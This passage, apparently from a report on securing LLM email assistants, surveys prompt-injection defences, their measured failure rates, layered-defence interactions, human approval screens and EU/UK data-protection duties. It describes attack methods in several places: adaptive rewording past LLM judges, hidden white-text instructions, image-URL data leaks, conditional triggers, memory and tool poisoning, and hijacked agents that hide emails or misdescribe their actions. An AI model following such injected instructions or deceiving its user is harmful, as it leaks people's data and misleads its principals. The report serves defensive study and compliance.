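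The AutoDojo tests, also from June 2026, covered more defences. An LLM rewrote each injection up to six times, given only the success rates of earlier versions. Against DRIFT, this more than doubled the attack success rate on each of the three main models, for example from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT's runtime judge is an LLM, so rewording can get an injection past it. In the later ROPE paper, the same kind of attack raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B.

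Results for Progent on AgentDyn conflict. The AutoDojo paper found rewording relatively ineffective against it, but the ROPE paper measured attack success above 12% on two models, one of which the AutoDojo paper also tested.

Rewording the injected text had a negligible effect on ROPE. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a given value in a tool call, ROPE makes the same decision however the attacker phrases the surrounding text. In AutoDojo they extend the argument to CaMeL, provided its policies are correct. Guarantees survived in designs where software applies rules that untrusted text cannot influence, while results were weaker in designs that let an LLM make or change decisions after hostile text had entered the system.

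Neither set of tests tried to exploit side channels or forge the origin labels. An attacker might also reach a goal using only actions the policy allows. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing this next.

### Redesigning the email assistant

Like Argus, all these designs start from a request by a trusted user, and the email assistant has no such request. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed most often when the user tells the agent to do whatever some outside text asks, which is close to the assistant's ordinary job. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of such cases, though there were only 24, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified the whole action.

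The firm therefore has to write the plan itself. In a redesigned assistant, a quarantined model reads the new email and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "renewal date", "latest invoice" or "other". Ordinary software rejects anything not on the list. It finds the customer whose registered address matches the sender, takes the one required fact from that customer's record and puts it in a prewritten reply. It sends the reply to the registered address and forwards any email labelled "other" to an employee.

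This design removes one of the three conditions for data theft, access to private data, because the model that reads the stranger's email cannot reach any customer record. If the email asks for other customers' details, the worst the model can do is return the wrong label. An attacker who forges a customer's address gains nothing, since the reply goes to the real customer. An attacker who has taken over the customer's mailbox could learn only what the customer could have asked for.

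The firm pays for this in lost functions:

| Function | Original assistant | Redesigned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a standard question, such as a renewal date | Writes its own reply | Sends a prewritten reply |
| Answering an unusual question, or several at once | Handles it | Passes it to an employee |
| Reading an attachment | Handles it | Passes it to an employee |
| Using earlier correspondence | Searches the mailbox | Not available |
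| Adapting to the customer's tone and language | Does so | Fixed wording, in languages the firm has prepared |

The firm could sample past emails to see how many fit a prewritten reply. If most do not, it could instead remove the original assistant's outbound channel. The assistant would keep its access to the mailbox and records but only draft replies, which an employee would send. The firm would lose unattended operation but keep nearly all other functions. The software that displays drafts must not load images or other outside content, because doing so could leak data, as in EchoLeak. The employee must also notice when a draft contains another customer's details.

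### Attacks that corrupt the answer

Some attacks succeed using only actions the agent is allowed to take. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that included an agent that summarises a user's inbox. An injected instruction makes the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave that email out of the summary. Both actions are part of the agent's normal work, and the user sees an ordinary summary. The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed the attack.

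In ROPE's tests, such attacks were common among those that the defence failed to block. Across both benchmarks and all models, 51 fixed attacks succeeded. In 23 of them, the only harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In another 21, the agent put harmful content in a message it was allowed to send, such as a phishing link in a direct message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let the agent take a sensitive value from text that an attacker could write.

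CaMeL's guarantee does not cover misleading text. Checking where a value came from doesn't help when the output is a summary of an outsider's document, because the summary has to draw on what the outsider wrote. Software can verify that an address matches one on file, but it has no comparable test for whether a summary is fair.

Designers can limit how far one document's influence spreads. When an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each file to a separate quarantined model that can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can still be mistaken for an invoice, but it cannot affect how any other file is judged. If a recruiter had each CV assessed separately in the same way, an applicant's hidden text could raise that applicant's score but not lower a rival's. The redesigned email assistant limits the problem further, because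 it can choose only a label.

### What a person approving an action needs to see

In many designs, a person decides the cases that software cannot settle. This helps only if the person can recognise a harmful action, and the final step of an attack may not look suspicious.

In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

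The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each. Half the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
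| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved more than half of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary approval prompt, and still approved nearly a quarter with the best screen. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a 7.9-percentage-point reduction in unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

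The best approval screen repeated the user's original restriction word for word. It named the exact tool, file and recipient, using the system's own records because a hijacked agent may describe its actions falsely. It also stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, for instance that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, linked that statement to the evidence, and showed where evidence was missing. The software should check again if the action changes after approval.

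A useful confirmation prompt from the email assistant would show the employee that the reply contains the records of 14 customers and that the recipient is not one of them. An employee asked only whether to send the reply would have little information on which to base the decision.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident. They missed it because they ran generic checks that could not reveal it or misread evidence that did.

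Approval fatigue makes this worse. Earlier research on consent dialogs and browser warnings found that people who see many harmless requests start approving requests out of habit. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were unsafe, so their figures are weak evidence about an employee who encounters one attack in thousands of messages. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals a day would also take nearly two hours.

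Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind their screen as an automatic block. It tracks which data went into each file and checks the pending action against the user's restriction. In 240 malicious runs with two small models, the block reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 110 to 13. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. They suggest letting the software allow or block actions in clear cases and asking a person only when there isn't enough evidence. An employee who gets a few of these requests a day has time to open the file.

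## Do the layers add up when they are combined?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use "multiple, overlapping layers" of security controls, known as defence in depth, so that one failure does not compromise the whole system. For the email assistant, the layers might be a classifier that screens incoming mail, a model trained to resist injection, and a second model that checks each tool call. In the same guidance, the agencies warn that agents consist of tightly coupled components, and that a subtle incompatibility between them can make the whole system fail. A firm that adds layers therefore needs to know how many more attacks they stop together and how they affect ordinary work.

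### The arithmetic of three layers

Suppose one layer lets through 20% of attacks and two others let through 10% each. If their failures are independent, an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The shares then multiply, so 0.2% of attacks (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002) get past all three.

If the same attacks get past all three layers, 10% get through, and the three layers together protect the firm no better than the strictest one would alone.

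Most real combinations fall somewhere between. For two layers that let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that passes both as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. With independent failures, ρ is zero and only the product remains. For two layers at 10% each, a correlation of 0.4 raises the result from 1% to 4.6%.

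False alarms also add up, because a legitimate task succeeds only if every filter passes it. If three filters each wrongly block 2% of legitimate tasks, and their errors are independent, together they block about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³), or about 588 of 10,000 genuine emails. If all three wrongly blocked the same emails, they would block only 200. A firm that chooses filters with different weaknesses may therefore catch more attacks but also block more legitimate tasks.

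### Why one attack can beat several layers

The 0.2% figure is calculated as if attacks were drawn at random from a fixed pool. An adaptive attacker revises an email until it passes every layer, then sends only that version. Extra layers may make that version harder to find, but multiplying their separate failure rates no longer predicts how often it succeeds.

Layers built on similar models tend to fail together even when no attacker is adapting to them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested layers on 560 agent actions that a safe system should block. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were LLMs that judged each action. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one LLM judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared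 with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent.

Using a judge from a different company barely helped. Yang could not determine how far the judges shared blind spots and how far some cases were hard for any judge. In either case, a second LLM judge added much less than expected from its own accuracy. Improving a layer can also add nothing to the combined system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by about 20% but caught no action that a group of three judges had missed.

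A layer can be independent of the others and still miss many dangerous actions. The rule layer missed 53% of them in cases about cloud systems and infrastructure, which the standard rules did not target. Yang's tests also did not include an adaptive attacker, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

A layer adds no protection against attacks in content it doesn't check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example using assumed detection rates, in which a classifier on user input lowers the success rate of indirect injection only from 80% to 76% because it doesn't check retrieved documents. Adding an output filter lowers the rate to 42%, and isolating untrusted text in a quarantined model lowers it to 4.2%.

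*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined four defences that cover different routes through a team of agents, such as messages between agents and results from tools. The attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Some of the remaining attacks used formats that the checks did not recognise.

### DefenseComposer: 13 defences in combination

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on combined injection defences. It tested 13 runtime defences, which work around a model without retraining it, alone and together.

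| Where they act | Defences | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | Spotlighting, Delimiters, InstructionPrevention, SandwichPrevention | Mark untrusted text or remind the model of its task |
| Text given to the model | PromptShield, PIGuard, SecInfer | Check for injections |
| Text given to the model | Paraphrasing, FocusAgent | Rewrite text or extract the relevant parts |
| Tool calls | ToolFilter | Limits the tools available |
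| Tool calls | TaskShield | Checks each proposed call against the task |
| Tool results | CommandSans, PromptArmor | Remove or neutralise suspicious text |

The test harness kept the agent, tasks, tools and attacks the same and changed only the defences. It also recorded what each defence received and passed on, so the researchers could trace a failed task to the step that caused the failure. They compared 66 configurations: one without defences, 13 single defences, 27 pairs, 20 sets of three and five sets of four. Each configuration was tested in 40 AgentDojo runs without an attack and 240 with one of six kinds of fixed attack. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

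| Defences | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters | 92.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 1.29 |
| ToolFilter | 52.5% | 52.9% | 4.2% | 0.47 |
| Delimiters + ToolFilter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| Delimiters + ToolFilter + CommandSans | 50.0% | 49.6% | 3.3% | 2.40 |
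| ToolFilter + TaskShield | 20.0% | 28.3% | 0.0% | 1.44 |
| Spotlighting + PromptArmor + TaskShield + CommandSans | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 3.14 |

Delimiters and ToolFilter worked better together than their separate results would suggest. If they had failed independently, about 3.5% of attacks would have succeeded, but only one of the 240 (0.4%) did. With both defences, the agent also completed more tasks under attack than with either alone.

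Adding CommandSans made this pair worse on every measure in the table. CommandSans was deleting the markers that Delimiters had put around untrusted text. When the researchers preserved the markers, the attack success rate with all three defences fell from 3.3% to zero, though the agent still completed only 52.5% of tasks when it was not under attack.

No attack succeeded against the four defences in the last row, but the agent completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks (5%). It would have completed about 40% if each defence had reduced task completion independently. The size of the loss depended on the model. With the same four defences, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of tasks, down from 77.5% without them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 50%, down from 82.5%.

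A model that already resists the attacks gains little protection from extra layers but still completes fewer tasks with them. With no defences, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to only 0.8% of the fixed attacks. Adding delimiters and ToolFilter reduced that to zero but lowered task completion by 15 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also wrote attacks tailored to particular combinations and to the order in which the defences ran. These attacks succeeded in 8 of 100 runs against Delimiters with ToolFilter, and in 8 of 100 against the set of four. The two extra defences had reduced the number of tasks completed but gave no measurable extra protection against an attacker who knew the setup. An automated search with up to five tries per task also found at least one successful attack against each of the three combinations it targeted. Many of those attacks looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing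 details.

Pairs that combined a text defence with a control on tools had an average attack success rate of 1.7%, compared with 7.1% for pairs of text defences. This fits Yang's finding about different kinds of layer, but the two groups contained different defences, some of which were stronger on their own.

### How the defences interfered with one another

Chen and colleagues examined the 38 ordinary tasks that the agent failed when all four defences were combined. An interaction between defences caused 30 of the failures, a single defence caused six, and the cause of the other two remained unclear.

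Some defences removed information that a later step needed. In one test, a user asked the agent to send a colleague a message beginning "Congrats". The paraphrasing defence changed this to "Congratulations", so the agent sent the wrong text. TaskShield is supposed to compare the agent's actions with the user's request, but it had also received the paraphrased version. Giving both the agent and TaskShield the original request solved the problem.

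Other conflicts came from the order in which the defences ran. CommandSans ignores text shorter than eight characters, so it would have left the seven-character title "Help me" alone. But Spotlighting ran first and added markers that made the title longer, so CommandSans removed "Help" as a command and the agent wrote "me" into the user's file. Running CommandSans first fixed this.

Defences also altered data they should have left unchanged. Spotlighting added its marker to the file number "3", so the file tool reported that no such file existed. The fix was to exempt file numbers from marking.

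One such repair, recording where cleaned text came from, raised task completion with the set of four layers from 5% to 35%, and still no fixed attack succeeded. That completion rate is less than half the undefended agent's.

The researchers turned their repairs into 11 rules and gave them to a coding agent, which used them to repair six pairs of defences that the researchers had not used to write the rules. Task completion rose from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 85.4% when the agent had only the defences' source code. Without the rules, the agent also damaged a working pair, reducing its completion rate from 100% to 71.4%. The test used only eight tasks, and no attack had succeeded even against the unrepaired pairs. It therefore provides evidence that the rules restore lost function, but little evidence about whether they improve security.

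### What makes a combination worthwhile

Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons and at least one is a deterministic control over the worst outcomes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) used fixed attacks on two small open-weight models to compare filters with a monitor, ordinary software that allows only the actions a task needs. Behind the monitor, the larger model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of runs, but the monitor let through only 7.7%. Adding spotlighting and a detector cut this to zero without reducing the number of legitimate tasks completed. The smaller model also reached zero, but its completion rate fell from 71% with the monitor alone to 44%.

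The researchers then simulated a model that always obeys the attacker. Filters alone stopped nothing. With the monitor, the attacker achieved some unauthorised effect in 23.1% of runs, and adding filters did not change that figure. None of those effects was severe. One example was a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write. The filters failed because the simulation assumed a fully obedient model, but the results show what the monitor still prevents after every probabilistic layer has failed.

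Human approval was a poor substitute for the monitor in the same simulation. A hijacked agent could keep sending requests until the reviewer mistakenly approved one, and severe actions went through in every run. Automatically refusing all requests after the first reduced this to 17.3% of runs. The reviewer's error rates were assumptions, but a limit on repeated requests is easy to add.

Results for a whole combination may not show how unevenly its layers contribute. In *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a test of defences for browser agents, 86.9% of attacks passed the first layer and 39.2% passed the first two. Only 0.88% passed the third, which checked actions against a policy. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found no leaks with an output filter, whether it ran alone or with every other defence. When the filter was removed from the full set, 23 of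 5,000 attacks leaked information, though the other defences limited how serious those leaks were.

The firm also has to test the assembled system, because results for its parts can mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six jailbreak defences separately and found that 47% of harmful requests could get past every one. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The 47% estimate already allowed for overlapping failures, so overlap alone does not explain the difference. With a seventh defence added, the combined system refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 60% refused by at least one defence in separate tests. Interactions between the defences made both security and usefulness worse than the separate tests predicted, though these figures come from an old, small model and may not carry over to email agents.

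The tests should record which layer stopped each attack. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) distinguishes attacks that the model refuses, attacks that it partly carries out, attacks that software then blocks, and attacks that succeed. In tests of malicious messages sent between agents, strong "untrusted" labels cut the share that got past the model's own refusal by 56 to 61 percentage points. A single attack success rate would not show whether the labels or the software behind them had stopped the attacks.

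For the email assistant, a reasonable combination would restrict lookups to the verified sender's own record, send replies only to the registered address, and screen incoming emails with a classifier. The firm could test this combination on past customer emails and on attacks written for that setup, then repeat the tests with each layer removed in turn. If more customers get answers without the classifier and no more attacks succeed, the firm has little reason to keep it. The lookup restriction needs a separate test in which software imitates a fully hijacked model and requests other customers' records. Otherwise, the restriction could appear unnecessary because the classifier had stopped every attack in the sample.

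## What do data protection regulators require?

The email assistant handles customers' names, contracts and messages, so a firm that runs it in the EU or the UK has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the UK GDPR. Both laws require security appropriate to the risk, but neither mentions prompt injection or prescribes a filter or a system design. The firm chooses its own controls and has to be able to show why they were enough.

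### What makes security "appropriate"

Article 32 has almost the same wording in both laws. An organisation must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, what it does with the data and why, and how likely and how severe the harm to people could be. It must then provide security that fits that risk. Where appropriate, this includes encryption, replacing names with codes, keeping systems confidential and reliable, restoring data after an incident, and regularly testing whether the measures work.

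Attempted attacks on the email assistant are likely because anyone can write to its mailbox. The severity of a successful attack depends on the records exposed. A leaked renewal date may do little harm, while a leaked bank statement or medical claim could lead to fraud. Limiting each lookup to the verified sender's own record would take modest development work, so the firm could hardly justify omitting it because of cost. It could more easily defend not using CaMeL, which failed every benchmark task that required replanning.

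Regular testing matters more for an LLM than for most software, because a vendor can change the model and attackers keep finding new wording for their attacks. Article 32 sets no testing interval. A firm that tested only once, by replaying a public list of old attacks, would have weak evidence of security, because adaptive attacks have beaten most of the defences that passed such tests.

A successful attack does not by itself prove that the firm broke the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in December 2023 that a leak alone does not show that security was inadequate, and that a court has to examine the actual measures. The case, C-340/21, followed the theft of personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court also held that in a claim for damages the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate. UK courts do not have to follow EU judgments made after Brexit,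 but they may take them into account.

The firm may therefore choose its measures, but it is accountable for that choice. If an attacker exploited an unforeseen chain of flaws, like EchoLeak, and firms using the product had no setting that could have stopped it, a firm that had limited what the product could read would have a reasonable defence. A firm whose assistant could read every customer's record, and sent them to a stranger who asked, would have a weak defence, because regulators and security agencies had publicly recommended least privilege.

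Article 5(1)(f) states much the same duty as a basic principle, called integrity and confidentiality. In the UK, the maximum fine for infringing Article 32 alone is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For infringing a principle, the maximum rises to £17.5 million or 4%. Integrity also covers unwanted changes to data. If the assistant could edit records, and an injected email made it overwrite a customer's address, the firm could have infringed the principle even though no data had leaked.

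### Design and impact assessments

Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. An organisation must build in safeguards both when it decides how to process data and while the system is running, and by default it may process only the data that each purpose needs. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), applies this rule to each step of an agent's work. For example, an email agent does not need the recipient's name to check a draft's grammar. It needs the name to send the message, but has no reason to analyse the content at that step. An assistant that can search every customer's record to answer one person is hard to reconcile with Article 25, even if nobody attacks it.

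A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the written risk assessment that Article 35 requires before processing likely to be high-risk for individuals. The AEPD considers AI agents a new technology but does not think that every use of one needs a DPIA. The need depends on the processing and the type of agent, so an organisation might use one agent for several purposes and need a DPIA for only some of them. For example, an assistant that reads medical claims for an insurer would almost certainly need a DPIA, while one that only confirms appointment times for a small garage might not. An organisation that already has a DPIA for a piece of work should review it before handing that work to an agent.

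If the DPIA shows a high risk that the firm cannot reduce, the firm must consult the regulator under Article 36 before processing the data. Filters and model training always leave some risk of prompt injection, but the remaining risk need not be high if the assistant can access very little.

### What the UK regulator has said

The ICO's blog post *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (14 May 2026) lists indirect prompt injection among the main AI-related threats to organisations. It also mentions tool poisoning, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in a tool's description. Most of the other listed threats, such as convincing phishing emails and deepfake calls, come from criminals using AI themselves.

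The ICO expects any organisation that uses or stores personal data to have the five technical controls in Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed scheme: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. It also expects organisations to have carried out the actions in the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice. It warns that "foundational security alone is not enough" against AI-powered threats, and calls for layers of defence so that if one control fails, others contain the damage.

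Of the five controls, access control limits the attack on the email assistant most, but only if the firm applies it to the agent as well as to its staff. The ICO's advice covers the agent because it applies least privilege to systems and applications too. Its wording about containing damage also supports limiting lookups over adding a second filter.

The post recommends monitoring for unexpected data transfers and abnormal use of APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests. It advises organisations to map what their suppliers can access and put security requirements in contracts. It also says that organisations whose AI tools process high-risk personal data should have a DPIA and safeguards against attacks on the AI, and should follow the government's voluntary AI security code. The post does not explain how to stop an injection, and a blog post has less weight than formal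 guidance. But the regulator has now named the attack publicly, so a firm would struggle to argue that it could not have known about it.

### What an auditor looks for

The ICO's *Information security and integrity*, part of its AI audit toolkit, is more specific about evidence. It pairs each control with a risk, often citing the article the organisation may infringe, and lists methods for meeting the ICO's expectations. The table applies some of these methods to the email assistant.

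| What the ICO looks for | Evidence it suggests | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A security assessment before launch | A threat model covering components, information flows and trust boundaries; advice from technical experts | A diagram of every route by which outsiders' text reaches the model, and what the model can then access |
| Regular testing | Penetration tests and independent reviews, with findings in a risk register | Results of injection attempts, repeated after each change of model |
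| Active monitoring | Logs of API requests, with suspicious ones investigated | Alerts when the assistant opens a record that is not the sender's |
| Restricted access | Permissions based on a legitimate need and reviewed regularly | The database permissions of the assistant's own account |
| Continuity and recovery | A documented recovery plan and backups | A procedure for staff to take over the mailbox |

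The toolkit does not name prompt injection. Its examples of security risks specific to AI models are data poisoning, model inversion, data leakage and model theft, and it devotes a control to attacks that extract information about the people in a model's training data. A firm could address all of these and still have an assistant that follows instructions in strangers' emails. The threat model is the item most likely to expose this weakness, because the firm must mark where untrusted text enters a system with privileges. The ICO links the lack of a full assessment to non-compliance with Article 32.

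### The promised guidance and code

In January 2026 the ICO published an early report on AI agents. *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes it as the first report on the topic from a data protection regulator. The ICO lists new cyber threats arising from the nature of agents among the risks, and gives an agent with access to a database it does not need as an example of poor implementation. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the ICO expressly said the report was not guidance.

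In May the ICO (2026) told ministers that it would work on dedicated guidance on agents and an AI code of practice in 2026/27. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described both as forthcoming on 13 November. Arnold & Porter note that agents are outside the ICO's three priority areas, which include automated recruitment and police facial recognition. The ICO is therefore more likely to examine an email assistant after a complaint or a breach than on its own initiative.

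The ICO has set out what it thinks the law already requires. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. Data security is one of six themes in the 37-page document. Nothing in the document is binding, but the answers will inform both the guidance and the statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). On the day the call opened, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

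Some of the questions suggest what the guidance may ask for. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests for evidence, five of them on data security. The ICO asks how organisations isolate sessions to keep each user's data separate. It also asks about logs that record which agent took each action and reveal any tampering. For the email assistant, isolating sessions would mean clearing one customer's message and record from the context window before the next email arrives. The ICO concedes that many of the problems with agents need technical solutions as well as policy.

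### The Spanish guidance on threats

The AEPD's 71-page guidance, published in February 2026, covers injection in much more detail than the ICO's blog post or audit toolkit. It is not binding, and the AEPD describes it as an introductory study, but it comes from an authority that enforces the GDPR.

The guidance distinguishes direct from indirect injection and describes several forms of attack. An attacker might hide instructions in an email as white text on a white background, or use an email to make the agent leak data through an image address, as in EchoLeak. An attacker can also add a condition, so that the agent follows the instruction only when someone asks it to summarise or export a file. In what the AEPD calls a long pipeline attack, false information enters early and passes through several steps. By the time it affects a decision, the agent has mixed it with legitimate data and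 can no longer trace where it came from.

Memory poisoning involves planting malicious documents in the repositories an agent consults, where they can influence later decisions about people. An agent's memory can also leak personal information. In an AEPD example, a customer-service agent stores past cases in one undivided long-term memory to improve its answers. A customer could use injected prompts to infer details about other customers or the employees who use the agent. The customer might ask a series of innocent-looking questions whose answers reveal the information only when combined, so a filter that checks each answer separately could pass them all.

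Much of the guidance concerns harm that can occur without an attacker, as when an agent reads more data than it needs or keeps it too long. These faults also make a prompt injection attack more damaging, because an assistant that keeps every customer's correspondence indefinitely gives an intruder more to steal.

### The Rule of 2 and the recommended measures

The AEPD's clearest test for the email assistant is the "Rule of 2", which began as a security rule for browsers and which others, including Meta, have adapted for agents. An agent may have at most two of these three properties without further protection:

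1. It processes content that nobody has checked for attacks.
2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It can take actions automatically.

The AEPD illustrates the rule with an agent that replies to email by itself. It concludes that an organisation should not allow such an agent to run if it accepts unchecked messages, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts without supervision. The original email assistant fits this description.

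The rule is stricter than Willison's "lethal trifecta" because it covers any automatic action, even one that sends no data out, such as rewriting the assistant's memory. The firm can have an employee approve every action, let the assistant read only content whose integrity and security the firm can guarantee (which is impractical for a public mailbox), or let the assistant act alone without access to personal data.

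The redesigned assistant, in which an isolated model only chooses a label and ordinary software looks up one fact, does not clearly fit any of these. The system as a whole still receives a stranger's message, opens a customer's record and replies automatically. Read literally, the rule might prohibit this. But the design probably meets the rule's purpose, because the stranger's text cannot determine whose record the software opens or where the reply goes. The AEPD calls the rule a starting point for analysis, so a firm that relies on this argument should set it out in its risk assessment.

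The AEPD recommends further measures for the design and operation of agents:

| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Instructions and data | Separate the two strictly, label where content came from, and validate inputs at every stage, including those from memory |
| Tools | Keep a list of approved services, and check both the inputs to each tool and the results it returns |
| Memory | Divide it by purpose, case or user, set retention periods, and switch off persistent memory for risky subtasks |
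| Human approval | Require it before irreversible actions such as deleting data, sending communications or making payments |
| Automatic limits | Stop the agent when it accesses data in bulk or drifts from its goal |
| Change control | Decide when updates go live, retest against known correct results, and be able to return to an earlier version |

Strict separation of instructions from data is the hardest of these measures to achieve, because the firm has to build it into the software around the LLM. The AEPD does not rank the measures or say how many attacks each one prevents, but it warns against "security theatre", meaning piling up measures without evidence that they work. Adding measures can also make a system less useful, as with the four combined defences that left an agent barely able to do ordinary tasks.

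The AEPD also says that a person who approves an AI system's actions needs training, independence from pressure, authority to change the outcome, and enough time and information for each decision. An employee who must decide whether to send a reply after seeing only a short description of it does not meet these conditions. The AEPD cautions organisations against blaming the approver for faults in the system's design.

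### Who is responsible for a vendor's system?

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the firm buys the email assistant from a vendor, the firm is still the controller, because it decided to use the assistant to answer its customers. The AEPD regards a vendor that supplies an entire agent as a processor to the extent that it handles personal data for the buyer's purposes.

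An agent may also call services from companies the firm has never dealt with. To work out their roles, the AEPD looks at what the relationship would be if the firm did the same work without an agent. A site that supplies opening hours and cannot link the request to a user has no data protection role. A company that hosts the model and receives customers' emails is a processor. If a clinic's agent sends a patient's expenses to an insurer, the insurer is a controller in its own right. A vendor that uses the firm's emails to retrain its models for its own purposes would also be a controller for that use. The firm must document these data flows and identify each party's role.

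Article 32 imposes security duties directly on processors as well as controllers, and one of the two Capita companies that the ICO fined was a processor for pension schemes. Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it needs a contract that covers security, subcontractors and help with breaches. If customers claim compensation, the processor is liable only if it broke its own legal duties or disregarded the controller's lawful instructions. A firm that is the controller can therefore expect claims even when a fault in its vendor's product contributed to the leak, though it may be able to recover part of the cost from the vendor.

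A vendor's contractual promise of "appropriate security" is little evidence that the product resists injection. In its November report on advertising, the ICO said organisations need evidence of a supplier's controls and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. The AEPD suggests running tests and studying incidents that other customers have reported. It also warns that online vendors often change their terms or service without notice, so a check at the time of purchase soon goes out of date.

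A small firm has little power to make a large vendor share test results, and it may be unable to inspect the model. The firm can still decide which mailboxes, files and tools to connect. A regulator could reasonably hold it responsible for those choices, even if only the vendor could have fixed the underlying flaw.

### Reporting a breach

A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If an injected email makes a firm's assistant send 14 customers' records to a stranger, the firm has had a breach. An injection that the model does not follow is not a breach, and neither is a newly discovered flaw that nobody has exploited. Firms therefore did not have to report EchoLeak merely because they used Copilot.

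The case is harder if the assistant opens the 14 records on the attacker's instructions but software blocks the message. No outsider receives anything, but the assistant has accessed the records for a purpose the firm never authorised. The firm could reasonably record this as a breach and conclude that it poses little risk to the customers. Article 33 requires controllers to document every breach, including those they do not have to report.

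Under the GDPR, a controller must notify the regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, Article 34 generally requires the controller to tell them as well. A vendor acting as processor must notify the controller without undue delay.

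An assistant that works unattended could send records out for weeks before anyone notices. The 72-hour notification deadline would not start until the firm became aware of the breach, but the regulator could treat the lack of monitoring as a failure under Article 32. The notification must describe, where possible, the kinds of data involved and roughly how many people and records the breach affected. The firm can supply these details in stages, but to establish them it needs logs that connect each incoming email to the records the assistant opened and the messages it sent. Without these logs, the firm might have to assume that the attacker obtained everything the assistant could reach.

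## What do AI, cybersecurity and financial rules require?

Data protection law applies to the email assistant because it handles personal data. Whether AI, cybersecurity and financial rules also apply depends on what the assistant is for, whether someone sells it as a product, and which sector its operator works in. The statutes in these three areas require resilience, risk management or supervision in general terms, and none mentions prompt injection. The documents that do mention it are mostly voluntary standards and guidance.

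### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

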